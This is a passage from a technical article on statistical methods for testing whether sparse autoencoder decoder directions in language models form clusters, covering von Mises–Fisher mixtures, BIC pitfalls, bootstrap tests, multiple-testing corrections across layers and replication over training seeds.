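Spherical k-means is a simpler algorithm that assigns each direction to the centre with which it has the largest cosine, replaces each centre by the average of its members scaled to length one, and repeats. Banerjee and colleagues showed that it is a special case of the mixture, where all components have equal weights and share a $\kappa$ that goes to infinity. The probabilities $p_{ih}$ then become 0 or 1. If the algorithm that fits the mixture already makes all-or-nothing assignments, it reduces to spherical k-means when the weights are equal and the components share a finite $\kappa$.

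In thousands of dimensions, the assignment probabilities are usually close to 0 or 1, so it hardly matters whether assignment is soft or hard. Estimating a separate concentration $\kappa$ for each component matters more. Banerjee and colleagues report that this helps most when clusters overlap, differ in size or have few members relative to the dimension, as clusters in a dictionary probably do.

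Both algorithms depend heavily on the initial centres. *A Geometric Analysis of Initialization Bias in Spherical K-means* (Balanov and Bendory, 2026) studies the algorithm on uniform data, which have no clusters. With unlimited data and two perpendicular starting centres, each centre has a cosine of 0.71 with its starting position after one iteration. With many nearly perpendicular centres in high dimension, and under a symmetry condition, this cosine approaches 1. The paper also shows that a weak signal changes the update only slightly, so k-means can largely return the analyst's initial guess even when clusters exist.

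A finite dataset adds a second problem, because each direction helps determine its own group's centre. Suppose an analyst splits 16,400 uniform directions at random into 100 groups of 164. A direction's contribution to its own group's average is enough to give it a cosine of $1/\sqrt{164}$ = 0.078 with that group's centre. The best of the 99 other centres typically reaches only 0.052. About 87% of the directions would therefore stay in their groups if each were reassigned to the nearest centre, even though the grouping is random. Leaving each direction out of its own group's average before comparing centres removes this effect. It is also wise to run the algorithm from many starting points and to distrust clusters that appear in only a few runs.

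### Axes, elongated groups, subspaces and background

The von Mises–Fisher distribution describes round groups of signed directions. Other kinds of group need other models.

| Model | Suitable data | Parameters per group, d = 2,304 |
|---|---|---|
| von Mises–Fisher | Round groups of signed directions, such as decoder vectors | 2,305 |
| Watson | Round groups of unsigned axes, such as principal components | 2,305 |
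| Angular central Gaussian | Elongated groups of unsigned axes | 2,655,360 |
| Subspace of dimension 3 | Directions that share a few dimensions but have no common centre | 6,903 |
| Uniform background | Directions that belong to no group | 1 |

For a Watson mixture with positive κ, the M-step replaces the average with the leading eigenvector of the weighted matrix $\sum_i p_{ih}u_iu_i^\top$. This matrix stays the same when any $u_i$ changes sign. *Directional Statistics in Machine Learning* (2016) notes that the k-means counterpart of this mixture is diametrical clustering, which groups strongly correlated and strongly anti-correlated vectors together. This is appropriate for axes, but not for decoder directions, because their signs have meaning.

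The M-step for an angular central Gaussian component is a weighted version of Tyler's estimator, which needs more directions than dimensions. A group of a few hundred directions therefore cannot determine a full covariance matrix when the activations have more dimensions than that. A workable version allows each group's spread to vary along only a few axes and keeps it equal along the rest.

Subspace clustering represents each cluster by a subspace instead of a centre. It assigns each direction to the subspace that contains the largest share of its squared length, then refits each subspace to its members by singular value decomposition. This would suit features arranged in a circle, such as the days of the week, whose average might be close to zero. Subspace membership is a poor measure of density, because directions in the same subspace can be spread evenly within it.

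The uniform background is a von Mises–Fisher component with κ fixed at zero. It is important for dictionaries because most latents may belong to no cluster. Without it, the model must assign every direction to a group, which makes the real groups look looser and creates spurious ones. Suppose 20 of the 16,384 directions have a cosine of 0.7 with each other and the rest are uniform. The cluster then has a κ of about 6,400, and the fitted model would assign a direction to it when its cosine with the centre exceeds 0.62. The members' cosines with the centre average 0.84, and almost no random direction in a dictionary of this size would exceed 0.1.

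### One hundred clusters that BIC misses

Adding components never worsens the best fit, so the likelihood alone cannot determine how many clusters there are. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is the log-likelihood minus a penalty of $\tfrac12\log n$ for every free parameter, and the model with the highest value is preferred. Software often reports −2 times this quantity, in which case the lowest value is best. BIC is popular and quick to compute, but it can miss obvious clusters in high dimensions.

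If 16,400 directions form 100 clusters of 164, with perpendicular centres and a mean cosine of 0.05 between members of the same cluster, then members have an average cosine of $\sqrt{0.05}$ = 0.224 with their centre, which corresponds to a κ of about 540. A member's cosine with any other centre is near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02, so an analyst who knew the centres could still assign essentially every direction correctly.

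The Bingham and Rayleigh tests both easily reject uniformity. The mean squared cosine is about 5.5% above $1/d$, so the standardised Bingham statistic is about 450. It would be about 470 if the centres were random instead of perpendicular. The standardised Rayleigh statistic is about 277.

To compare the mixture with the uniform model, start with the gain in likelihood. The estimated centre fits its own members slightly better than the true centre does, so the squared mean resultant length within a cluster is

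$$\bar r^2 = 0.05+\frac{0.95}{164}=0.0558 .$$

The gain per cluster is therefore

$$164\times\left\{-1152\,\log(1-0.0558)\right\}\approx 10{,}800 .$$

The mixture also spreads its probability over 100 components, which lowers the log-likelihood by log 100 ≈ 4.6 per direction, or about 755 per cluster, leaving a net gain of about 10,100.

Each cluster has 2,303 parameters for its centre, one for its concentration and one for its weight, so the penalty is

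$$\frac{2305}{2}\,\log 16400\approx 11{,}200 .$$

The penalty exceeds the gain for every cluster, and the uniform model has the better BIC by about 109,000 units of log-likelihood. The mixture would have the better BIC only if the cosine within clusters were above about 0.055, whereas the Bingham test would reject uniformity at a cosine of about 0.003.

The dimension nearly cancels from this comparison, because the gain and the penalty are both proportional to it. A cluster of m directions passes roughly when

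$$-\log(1-\bar r^2) > \frac{\log n}{m},$$

so what matters is the number of members. In the running example, a cluster of 20 needs a mean cosine of about 0.36.

The penalty is so large because the usual derivation of BIC assumes that all n observations help to estimate every parameter, whereas here only 164 directions help to estimate any one centre. Replacing log n by log 164 would lower the penalty to about 5,900 per cluster, and BIC would then clearly favour the mixture. The lower penalty would still be strict enough for random data, since one round of spherical k-means on uniform directions produces a gain of only about 1,700 per cluster.

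Using fewer parameters also lowers the penalty. *Mixture of von Mises-Fisher distribution with sparse prototypes* (2022) adds a separate penalty that sets many coordinates of each cluster centre to zero. This makes sense when each coordinate has its own meaning, for example when it represents a word in a document. It is less natural for the residual stream, where there is no obvious reason for a cluster centre to involve only a few coordinates.

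A different approach is to fit too many components and merge the similar ones. You, Shung and Giuffrè (2025), in *Learning over von Mises–Fisher Distributions via a Wasserstein-like Geometry*, measure the squared distance between two components as the squared angle between their centres plus

$$(d-1)\,(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2,\qquad \sigma_h=\kappa_h^{-1/2} .$$

The derivation treats each component as a small Gaussian cloud with standard deviation $\sigma_h$, or variance $1/\kappa_h$, in each direction along the sphere. At κ = 540 in 2,304 dimensions, the cloud's total variance would be 4.3, which is impossible for points on a sphere of radius one. The approximation needs κ to be well above d, so it suits groups of near-duplicates better than loose clusters like these.

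### Held-out likelihood, the gap statistic and the bootstrap

Held-out likelihood requires no penalty. The analyst fits the model to part of the directions and computes the likelihood of the rest. In the example with 100 clusters, fitting to half of the data leaves 82 members per cluster. The estimated centres then have a cosine of about 0.90 with the true ones, and the held-out directions have an average cosine of about 0.20 with the estimated centre of their cluster. If the algorithm finds the right groups, the mixture beats the uniform model by about 40 units per held-out direction, or 330,000 in total. On uniform data, the same mixture would do worse than the uniform model because its centres would fit only the noise in the training half.

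To choose K, the analyst repeats this for several values and picks the one with the highest held-out likelihood. Near-duplicate directions can distort the comparison, since a held-out direction looks predictable if the training half contains a copy of it. It is best to merge near-duplicates or keep them in the same half.

The gap statistic compares the real data with random reference data. For each K, the analyst clusters both and computes a measure of spread, such as $W_K=\sum_i(1-\mu_{h(i)}^\top u_i)$, where $h(i)$ is the cluster of direction i. The gap is the average of $\log W_K$ over the reference sets minus its value for the real data. The usual rule takes the smallest K at which the gap is no more than one standard error below the gap at K + 1. With the correct grouping in the example, the average cosine with the cluster centre is about 0.24, compared with a little under 0.1 for 100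 clusters fitted to uniform directions. This gives a gap of about 0.17, far more than chance variation would produce. With uniform reference sets, the gap statistic would also favour splitting an elongated cloud, so it is better to draw the reference sets from the covariance-matched null.

A bootstrap likelihood ratio test gives a p-value for K components against a simpler model:

1. Fit both models to the real directions and record the difference in log-likelihood.
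2. Simulate B sets of directions from the simpler fitted model.
3. Fit both models to every simulated set, with the same number of starts and the same limits on κ.
4. Count how often the simulated difference is at least as large as the real one, and use the usual formula for a simulated p-value.

Refitting makes the test fair because the algorithm searches the simulated sets for clusters as thoroughly as it searches the real one. At the speeds assumed earlier, fitting 999 simulated sets with 100 components, ten starts and 50 rounds per start would take about ten hours on a processor or six minutes on a graphics card.

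### Why the chi-squared distribution fails

The bootstrap is unnecessary for many pairs of models in which one is a special case of the other, because twice the difference in log-likelihood approximately follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of extra parameters. This works when comparing the uniform distribution with a single von Mises–Fisher distribution, because κ and μ combine into one vector κμ, which is zero for the uniform distribution. The resulting test is nearly the same as the Rayleigh test.

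The chi-squared approximation fails when testing one component against several, because both ways of removing the second component break its assumptions. If the second component's weight is zero, the null lies on the edge of the allowed range, since weights cannot be negative, and the component's centre and concentration no longer affect the likelihood. If the second component has the same centre and concentration as the first, its weight can take any value. The fitting algorithm can therefore search the whole sphere for the centre that best fits the noise, and the chi-squared distribution does not account for this search.

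The error can be large. Suppose a small component with a κ of 6,400 and a weight of 1/16,384 is added to the model of a uniform dictionary of 16,384 directions, centred on one of those directions. This raises the log-likelihood by about 2,400, so the test statistic is about 4,850. The component adds 2,305 parameters, and the chi-squared distribution with that many degrees of freedom has a mean of 2,305 and a standard deviation of 68. The statistic is about 37 standard deviations above that mean, so the test would count a single random direction as a cluster.

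The statistic grows without limit as κ increases. BIC has the same problem, because the improvement in fit from such a component exceeds the BIC penalty once κ passes about 14 million. Any software that fits these mixtures therefore needs an upper limit on κ or a minimum cluster size.

### Testing clusters on the data that produced them

Running a clustering algorithm and then testing whether the resulting groups differ is not a valid test for clustering, because the algorithm always produces groups that differ, even when the data have no clusters. If an analyst cuts 16,384 uniform directions in half across an arbitrary axis, the two halves have average cosines of +0.017 and −0.017 with that axis, a difference of about 170 standard errors in an ordinary t-test. Comparing cosines within and between clusters has the same problem.

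Splitting the sample can help, but only if the analyst does not assign the second half to clusters before testing it. If the analyst finds two groups in one half, assigns each direction in the other half to the nearer centre, and tests for a difference, the assignment itself creates the difference. A valid test fixes a centre from the first half, computes its cosine with every direction in the second half, and compares the whole distribution with that of simulated sets. In the example of 100 clusters, about 82 of the 8,200 new directions would have cosines near 0.20 and the others would hardly exceed 0.08, a gap that is good evidence of a separate group. Because both halves of a dictionary come from the same training run, a second dictionary trained from another random start is a stronger check.

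SigClust avoids the problem by clustering the simulated data too, but it tests only a split into two groups, so it can miss many small clusters. In the same example, a split with 50 clusters on each side explains about 0.05% of the variance, roughly as much as cutting a uniform dictionary across its longest axis.

Selective inference uses all the data and corrects the p-value. The corrected p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a difference at least as large as the observed one among datasets that the algorithm would have divided in the same way. Such methods exist for hierarchical clustering and k-means. They usually assume Gaussian noise with a known or well-estimated covariance, often with equal variance along every axis, so anisotropy in a dictionary may be mistaken for clusters. For decoder directions, held-out checks and the bootstrap seem more trustworthy.

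### Mixtures of feature effects

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee et al., 2026) fits von Mises–Fisher mixtures to the effects of SAE latents on a model's output. The researchers used three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed each selected latent from the reconstruction in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of the 256,000 possible next tokens changed. Scaled to length one, these changes form a small set of directions for each latent. If the set has several clusters, the latent affects the output in several distinct ways.

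They fitted one to four components with four starts each and chose the number by BIC. They accepted a mixture only if it also passed several checks:

- every component had at least 10% of the weight
- the mean cosine within every component was at least 0.70
- the weighted mean cosine within components was at least 0.10 above the mean cosine of the whole set
- the assignments stayed similar when they refitted the mixture to random subsets of 80% of the contexts

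Hoang and colleagues selected latents for their role in recalling which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 with enough usable contexts, 12 counted as mixtures. None of the 239 selections for tasks such as copying and translation did. Most sets were diffuse or fitted none of the categories. The researchers checked whether each set followed a single direction or axis before they checked for mixtures, but only 39 of the 10,632 did, so this order cannot have hidden many mixtures.

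The additional checks are sensible because, with 64 contexts, BIC favours a second component if it reduces $1-\bar r^2$ by only about 6%. However, none of the checks compares the directions with an unclustered set of the same shape. Directions spread evenly along a 120-degree arc would favour four components under BIC and pass every check except perhaps the last, so some of the 12 mixtures may be continuous arcs. The scarcity of mixtures is more convincing, since a procedure that could mistake arcs for clusters still found almost none. But this result concerns the effects of single latents and does not directly show whether decoder directions cluster.

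### Mixtures on whitened CLIP embeddings

The CLIP model represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, whitened these vectors, scaled them to length one and fitted a von Mises–Fisher mixture. They argue that without whitening, the mixture components would follow the axes of greatest variance instead of groups with a shared meaning. But whitening can hide real clusters, as noted earlier.

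They compared how well the mixture and a single Gaussian recognise unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of images from COCO, a standard collection of photographs, as familiar, the Gaussian also accepted 68% of images from other categories and the mixture accepted 48%. When only COCO images of rare concepts counted as familiar, the Gaussian accepted 75% and the mixture 33%.

These results are weaker evidence for clusters than they seem, because Yu and colleagues fitted the mixture to the COCO validation images and evaluated it on the same images. With 5,000 images and 500 components, each component has about ten members. Even if the data were pure noise in 768 dimensions, an image would have a cosine of about 0.32 with the centre of its own component, because it contributed to that centre. A new image would have a cosine of about 0.11 with the nearest of the 500 centres.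 The results could therefore be partly due to overfitting. Fitting the mixture to COCO's much larger training set would have avoided this problem.

The number of components is also unresolved. Yu and colleagues tried six values from 70 to 1,000 and scored how well the words associated with an image's components matched its captions. With ten words per component, the scores ranged only from 0.670 to 0.673. Choosing 500 therefore has little effect on caption matching, but it is not an estimate of how many clusters CLIP has.

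### Subspace clustering of decoder directions

Levinson is the closest of the three to the running example. The study divided the 16,384 decoder directions of a dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B into 512 subspace clusters, and separately into 768. The aim was to find groups of latents that together represent a mixture of several states, such as first, second and third person. The combined contribution of such a group to the residual stream should fill a triangle, or its higher-dimensional counterpart, with one state at each corner.

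Thirteen clusters, with 4 to 26 latents each, passed a geometric screening for this shape. Levinson also divided the same latents at random into groups of the same sizes, and three of those groups passed. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would have a probability of about 0.01. That calculation treats the clusters as independent, but they are not, because the real and random groups were formed from the same latents.

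The main test was whether position within the triangle predicted the next token better than any single latent did. Five of the 13 real clusters passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of the three random groups did. (According to a table caption in the paper, one random group passed, but the p-values in the table agree with the text.) This contrast is weak because there were only three random groups. If five of the 16 groups had passed regardless of type, all five would be real clusters about 29% of the time. The p-values for individual clusters, some below $10^{-15}$, were calculated as if 50 predicted tokens were independent, although they come from the same samples.

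Random groups of real latents are also an easy null to reject when testing for clustering. The algorithm chose the real groups because their directions fit a common subspace, and it would have found such groups in any dictionary. The 768 clusters contain about 21 directions each. Even for 21 random directions, the best three-dimensional subspace contains at least 14% of their squared length, compared with 0.08% for a subspace chosen in advance. Showing that the decoder directions cluster would require running the same subspace clustering on covariance-matched random dictionaries and comparing how well the subspaces fit. Levinson examined whether particular groups of latents work together, which does not require this comparison, and presents the findings as preliminary.

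## Correcting for many layers, pairs and analyses

Suppose an analyst runs one test at the 0.05 level on each of the 26 layers in the running example. If the null is true in every layer and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false rejection is $1-0.95^{26}$, or 74%. Corrections for multiple testing bring this chance back to 5%, and for full dictionaries they reduce power only slightly. They do not measure how much the layers differ, because that requires training several SAEs per layer.

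### What multiplies

| Source of extra tests | Number in the running example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of directions | 134,209,536 per layer | Use a statistic that covers all pairs, such as the largest cosine |
| Cluster counts | One per value of K tried | Repeat the choice of K on every simulated set |
| Preprocessing choices | 144 combinations | Fix one in advance |
| SAE widths and sparsity settings | Several per layer | Fix one per layer, or correct for all |
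| Test statistics | 4 in the default set | Correct |
| Layers | 26 | Correct |

Running all four tests on every layer with all 144 preprocessing combinations would produce 14,976 tests. About 750 of them would reject at the 0.05 level even if every null were true. Fixing one combination in advance reduces the number to 104.

The large number of pairs matters little. For a single pair chosen in advance, a cosine above 0.034 is significant. The packing test covers all the pairs in a layer, which raises the limit to about 0.13. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, extends this to all 26 layers and their 3.5 billion pairs and raises the limit only to about 0.14. Large cosines occur so rarely by chance that even a million dictionaries would raise it only to about 0.17.

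The analyst also has to decide which tests to correct together. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly groups tests by the claim they support. The claim that some layer of Gemma 2 2B has clusters uses 26 tests. A claim about layer 12 alone uses only one if the analyst chose that layer before seeing any results.

### Error rates and corrections

The family-wise error rate is the probability of rejecting at least one true null. The false discovery rate is the expected share of rejected nulls that are true, counted as zero when there are no rejections. Controlling the family-wise rate is stricter, because it also controls the false discovery rate. Fischer, Barry and Ramdas (2024), in *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values*, describe the false discovery rate as more appropriate for large exploratory studies and the family-wise rate as the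 norm for confirming a result.

Three common methods start by sorting the m p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.

- Holm's method compares $p_{(1)}$ with $\alpha/m$, $p_{(2)}$ with $\alpha/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is too large. It controls the family-wise error rate and always rejects at least as much as Bonferroni.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest k with $p_{(k)} \le k\alpha/m$ and rejects the k nulls with the smallest p-values. It controls the false discovery rate.
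- The Benjamini–Yekutieli method does the same with the stricter limit $k\alpha/(m h_m)$, where $h_m = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$. For 26 layers, $h_m$ is 3.85.

Suppose ten of the 26 layers have a p-value of 0.004 and the rest are above 0.05. Holm's method rejects nothing, because its first limit is 0.0019. The limit for the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.019 under Benjamini–Hochberg and 0.0050 under Benjamini–Yekutieli, so both reject all ten. If the ten p-values were 0.01, only Benjamini–Hochberg would reject them.

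Holm and Benjamini–Yekutieli are valid however the tests depend on each other. Benjamini–Hochberg needs independence or a form of positive dependence called PRDS, which roughly means that a larger p-value for one true null never makes larger p-values elsewhere less likely. Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, notes that PRDS is quite restrictive and that Benjamini–Hochberg seems to work in many cases that violate it. PRDS is hard to justify for two-sided tests, such as the recommended versions of Rayleigh and Bingham, so Benjamini–Hochberg is a reasonable approximation for them but does not guarantee control of the false discovery rate.

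Goeman's closed Benjamini–Hochberg procedure never rejects fewer nulls than the original and is valid under PRDS. On one standard dataset of 4,289 tests, it rejected 801 nulls, while the original rejected 767. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2025) improved Benjamini–Yekutieli in the same way. The improved version rejected 145 nulls on the same data, up from 129, and remains valid under any dependence between tests.

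### Why tests on different layers are dependent

Each layer only adds an update to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations, and SAEs trained on them may learn similar directions. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) matched SAE latents one to one across layers of Gemma 2 2B by the similarity of their weights. They asked a language model whether the descriptions of matched latents meant the same thing. Almost none did in the early layers, but agreement rose after layer 10. When the matching started from layer 10, 12 or 20, the similarity remained substantial for about five layers. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites this work for the claim that most residual-stream features stay relatively unchanged across layers, which seems too strong for the early layers.

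The Gemma Scope dictionaries may also depend on each other because every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed, as DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*). If training had left the vectors unchanged, all 26 dictionaries would presumably be identical. The family-wise error rate without correction would then be 5% instead of the 74% expected from independent tests, but a false rejection in one layer would come with false rejections in the other 25. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed contributed to the matches across layers. It is probably not the whole explanation, because a shared seed should favour matches between latents with the same index, and Balagansky and colleagues found that such latents matched poorly in neighbouring layers.

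Test statistics from two layers can be less strongly correlated than the similarity of their features suggests. Suppose every latent has a cosine of 0.7 with its counterpart in the next layer and the differences are random. Under the uniform null, the cosine between any two latents in one layer then has a correlation of $0.7^2 = 0.49$ with the cosine between their counterparts. The Rayleigh statistics of the two layers also have a correlation of 0.49, while the Bingham statistics have a correlation of only $0.7^4 = 0.24$.

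### Simulating the maximum over layers

The Westfall–Young method takes advantage of dependence between tests by simulating them all together. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) describes the version based on p-values. The analyst computes one p-value per test in each simulated dataset and records the smallest. The 5% quantile of these minima is the significance threshold for every test. An analyst who uses test statistics instead puts them all on the same scale and records the largest.

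This method always controls the probability of a false rejection when every null is true. When some nulls are false, it still does so if their being false does not change the joint distribution of the p-values for the true ones. Meinshausen and colleagues proved that if the tests fall into many small independent blocks and few nulls are false, no other method with a single limit does noticeably better as the number of tests grows.

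For decoder directions, the simulation has to preserve the relations between layers. One way is to extend the covariance-matched null:

1. Match latents across layers, so that row i of every layer's matrix holds the same feature, and subtract each layer's mean.
2. Draw a random n × n rotation that leaves a column of ones unchanged. Multiply all 26 matrices by this same rotation, which replaces each latent's vector with a random combination of all the vectors in its layer.
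3. Add back the means and scale every row to length one.
4. Compute the test statistic in each layer. After B repetitions, standardise the statistics layer by layer, using the mean and standard deviation over the simulated sets and the real one.
5. Record the largest standardised value in each simulated set. A layer's adjusted p-value comes from the usual formula, with these maxima as the simulated values.

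The rotation exactly preserves each layer's mean and covariance and the covariances between matched rows of different layers. The rescaling in step 3 changes them slightly. On the graphics card assumed earlier, 999 joint simulations would take about an hour.

Without matching, row i would hold unrelated features in different layers, and the simulation would lose most of the dependence. The matches in Gemma 2 2B seem good enough from about layer 10. Differences in sparsity between the dictionaries may partly explain the poorer matches in earlier layers, since Balagansky and colleagues obtained better matches with dictionaries of similar sparsity. For layers without good matches, the analyst can draw separate rotations. This treats the layers as independent, which generally makes the test stricter if they are positively dependent, so it reduces power but should not cause extra false rejections.

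Two other nulls preserve the dependence between layers without any matching. If the latents get their labels from labelled documents, the analyst can shuffle the document labels and use the same shuffle to relabel the latents in every layer. If the null is a random network, each network can supply dictionaries for all 26 layers. Nineteen networks, the minimum for testing a single layer, are then enough to test all 26 jointly, whereas separate tests with a Bonferroni correction would need 519.

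Accounting for dependence between the layers gains little power, even in the best case, where the 26 layers form about five blocks of perfectly dependent tests. The formula of Meinshausen and colleagues then gives a limit of $1-0.95^{1/5}$ = 0.0102 for each p-value, about five times Bonferroni's 0.0019, but this lowers the limit on the largest cosine only from 0.138 to 0.133. The real dependence is probably much weaker, so Holm's method is good enough for most purposes.

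### How many simulations each method needs

A strict correction may require a p-value below 1/(B + 1), the minimum for B simulations.

| Method | Valid dependence | Simulations for a lone rejection among 26 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Holm | Any | 519 per layer |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Independence or PRDS | 519 per layer |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | Any | 2,004 per layer |
| Westfall–Young | Whatever the simulation reproduces | 19 joint sets |

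The figure for Holm comes from 1/(B + 1) ≤ 0.05/26. For Benjamini–Yekutieli, the limit is divided by a further 3.85. With the usual 999 simulations, Benjamini–Yekutieli cannot reject anything unless at least three layers have the smallest possible p-value. Nineteen joint sets are the minimum, and several hundred would give a more stable result.

*Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (Majhi, 2026) shows how much the choice of correction can matter. The study measured how far the activations of different image classes overlap in image classifiers and tested whether the overlap changed between training epochs, correcting for 45 pairs of classes at a time. Benjamini–Hochberg gave 2,707 rejections and Benjamini–Yekutieli only 254. But each p-value came from eight subsets of the images and could not be below 2/256, so Benjamini–Yekutieli could reject only if at least 31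 of the 45 p-values were at this minimum. Much of the loss may therefore come from the coarse p-values rather than weak effects. Majhi also notes that sharper corrections would have needed permutations aligned across the tests, which the study had not kept. Saving every simulated statistic is worthwhile for this reason.

Omitting the +1 terms from the p-value formula is a worse error when there are many tests. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. About 30 genes would have a p-value of exactly zero by chance, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them.

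Fischer and colleagues reduce the number of simulations by letting the analyst stop early. In the simplest version, the analyst chooses a number h and stops after h exceedances at the latest. Until then, the p-value after t simulations with L exceedances is $h/(t+h-L)$, which is valid whenever the analyst stops. With h = 10 and no exceedances in any of the 26 layers, Benjamini–Hochberg can reject all the nulls after 190 simulations per layer, whereas rejecting the null for only one layer would take 5,190 simulations of that layer without an exceedance.

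### When the test rejects in every layer

For the uniform null, correction will usually make no difference. Correcting the two-sided Bingham test for 26 layers raises the critical value of $Z_B$ from 1.96 to 3.10, which lowers the effective dimension at which the test rejects from 2,303.4 to 2,303.1. The power law implies an effective dimension of about 1,200 for layer 12, which would make $Z_B$ about 7,500.

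Knowing how much the layers differ is more useful, but p-values do not measure this. The test may reject in layer 12 but not in layer 3 even if the two layers are equally clustered. Test statistics are also poor measures for comparing layers, because a layer with fewer dead latents gets a larger $Z_B$ even if the geometry is the same.

Majhi's study had a similar problem. Its first statistic was measured in units of activation length, and activations spread out early in training. Using this statistic, the study found 5,633 significant changes, and all those in the first epoch were opposite to the expected direction. With a unitless version, it found 2,707 and got the expected direction. For decoder directions, the mean cosine and the effective dimension avoid both problems. The dictionaries should also have similar sparsity. Those that Balagansky and colleagues used for Gemma 2 2B average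 between 59 and 141 non-zero strengths per token, and a difference between layers could reflect this variation.

### Training runs as replicates

To say whether two layers differ, the analyst needs to know how much the effect size would vary if someone retrained the SAEs. Resampling the latents of one dictionary shows only how the result depends on which of those latents are included. The standard bootstrap also distorts the result, because it draws n directions with replacement, which creates about 8,200 pairs of exact copies in the running example. The copies alone would lower the effective dimension of a uniform dictionary from 2,304 to about 2,020. Drawing a subset without replacement avoids copies but still doesn't measure variation between training runs.

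Training runs can differ a lot in their individual latents. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. For a layer of Pythia-160M, only 42% of latents had a close counterpart in the other SAE. For a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B, only 30% did. With nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still appeared in no other run.

The overall geometry seems much more stable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. They compared stable latents, which reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, with unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%. The effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors fills, was 80% to 81% of the full dimension for the stable latents in every run, and 59% to 65% for the unstable ones.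 The unstable latents occupied much the same subspace in each run, but their individual directions differed. Clustering measures may be similarly stable, though nobody seems to have checked this for the statistics recommended here.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) is a good model for such a study, although it is about image encoders. It used five SAEs in each of three settings, reported ranges over runs, fixed its main comparisons in advance and marked every analysis added later. In two of the settings, it also trained SAEs on artificial Gaussian activations with the same covariance as the real ones. This control would also be useful for clustering, because it would show how much clustering SAE training produces from anisotropy alone.

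Suppose an analyst trains five SAEs per layer, 130 in all, and the effective dimension varies between runs with a standard deviation of 16 in every layer. The difference between two layers' averages then has a standard error of $16\sqrt{2/5}$, or about 10. A 95% interval for one comparison chosen in advance extends about 20 on either side. Intervals that cover all 325 pairs of layers at once with 95% confidence extend about 40. These widths assume independent runs. If every layer uses the same five seeds, the analyst should compute the differences seed by seed and base the intervals on those. The published Gemma Scope dictionaries cannot replace these runs, because each layer's dictionaries differ in sparsity and reportedly share a seed.

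### From a global test to layers to clusters

Testing in stages avoids spending effort and error probability on clusters in layers that show no sign of them.

1. Test whether any layer is more clustered than its covariance-matched simulations, using the largest standardised statistic over all layers. If the test does not reject, stop.
2. Use the adjusted p-values from the same simulations to find the layers responsible.
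3. In those layers only, propose specific clusters, and test them on dictionaries from a second training run with a different seed.

The first stage uses the covariance-matched null because a global test of uniformity would not screen out any layers. The second training run reduces the number of simulations needed in the third stage. If five layers pass and each has 20 candidate clusters, the analyst has to correct for only 100 tests, because the new run played no part in choosing them. That requires 1,999 simulations per test, compared with 10,399 for testing 20 clusters in each of the 26 layers.

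### Knockoffs for SAE features

Enkhbayar's study controlled the false discovery rate when testing which individual latents help to predict whether a film review is positive. It used 4,096 sentences and tested the 512 most active of 32,768 latents at one layer of Pythia-70M.

For each latent, Enkhbayar generated a knockoff, an artificial variable with the same correlations with the other latents but no information of its own about the label. A logistic regression then predicted the label from all 1,024 variables. Each latent's score $W_j$ is the absolute size of its coefficient minus that of its knockoff. A latent with nothing to add is equally likely to score above or below zero, so the number of very negative scores estimates the number of false positives among the very positive ones. The method selects all latents with a score of at least τ, the smallest threshold for which

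$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j\le-\tau\}}{\#\{j: W_j\ge\tau\}}\le 0.1 .$$

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. By the formula, at most 11 can have scored −0.158 or lower.

The method guarantees that the expected share of false discoveries is at most 10%. This is an average over repetitions, and the share in any one study can be higher, so the guarantee doesn't support the paper's suggestion that researchers could report that at most 10% of the 129 are false. The method may also have missed some latents that carry signal among the other 75%. The guarantee assumes that the knockoffs reproduce the joint distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian model, which is a poor fit for strengths that are never negative and often zero.

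A false discovery here is a selected latent that adds nothing to the prediction once the other latents are known. If two latents are near-copies, neither adds much, so the method may select neither, even though they carry a strong signal. Tight clusters of latents can therefore reduce its power.

The method does not test whether directions cluster or whether the model uses a latent to reach its answer. However, the 129 latents were selected using film reviews, not geometry, so an analyst could test whether their directions cluster by treating them as a labelled group in a permutation test and drawing the random sets from the same 512 candidates.

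## What a rejection shows about a model's features

Rejecting the null hypothesis supports a claim about a list of vectors. Researchers usually want to make a claim about the model, for example that it stores related features close together or that its computations depend on this arrangement. Moving from the first claim to the second takes several steps, and each needs its own evidence.

### Six claims and the evidence for each

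| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The directions are not independent and uniform | Any test of uniformity |
| Mean and covariance do not explain the pattern | More close pairs, or another such statistic, than in covariance-matched simulations |
| Separate clusters exist | Gaps between groups that also appear in held-out directions and are wider than in the simulations |
| The clusters recur | The same centres or subspaces in SAEs trained from other seeds |
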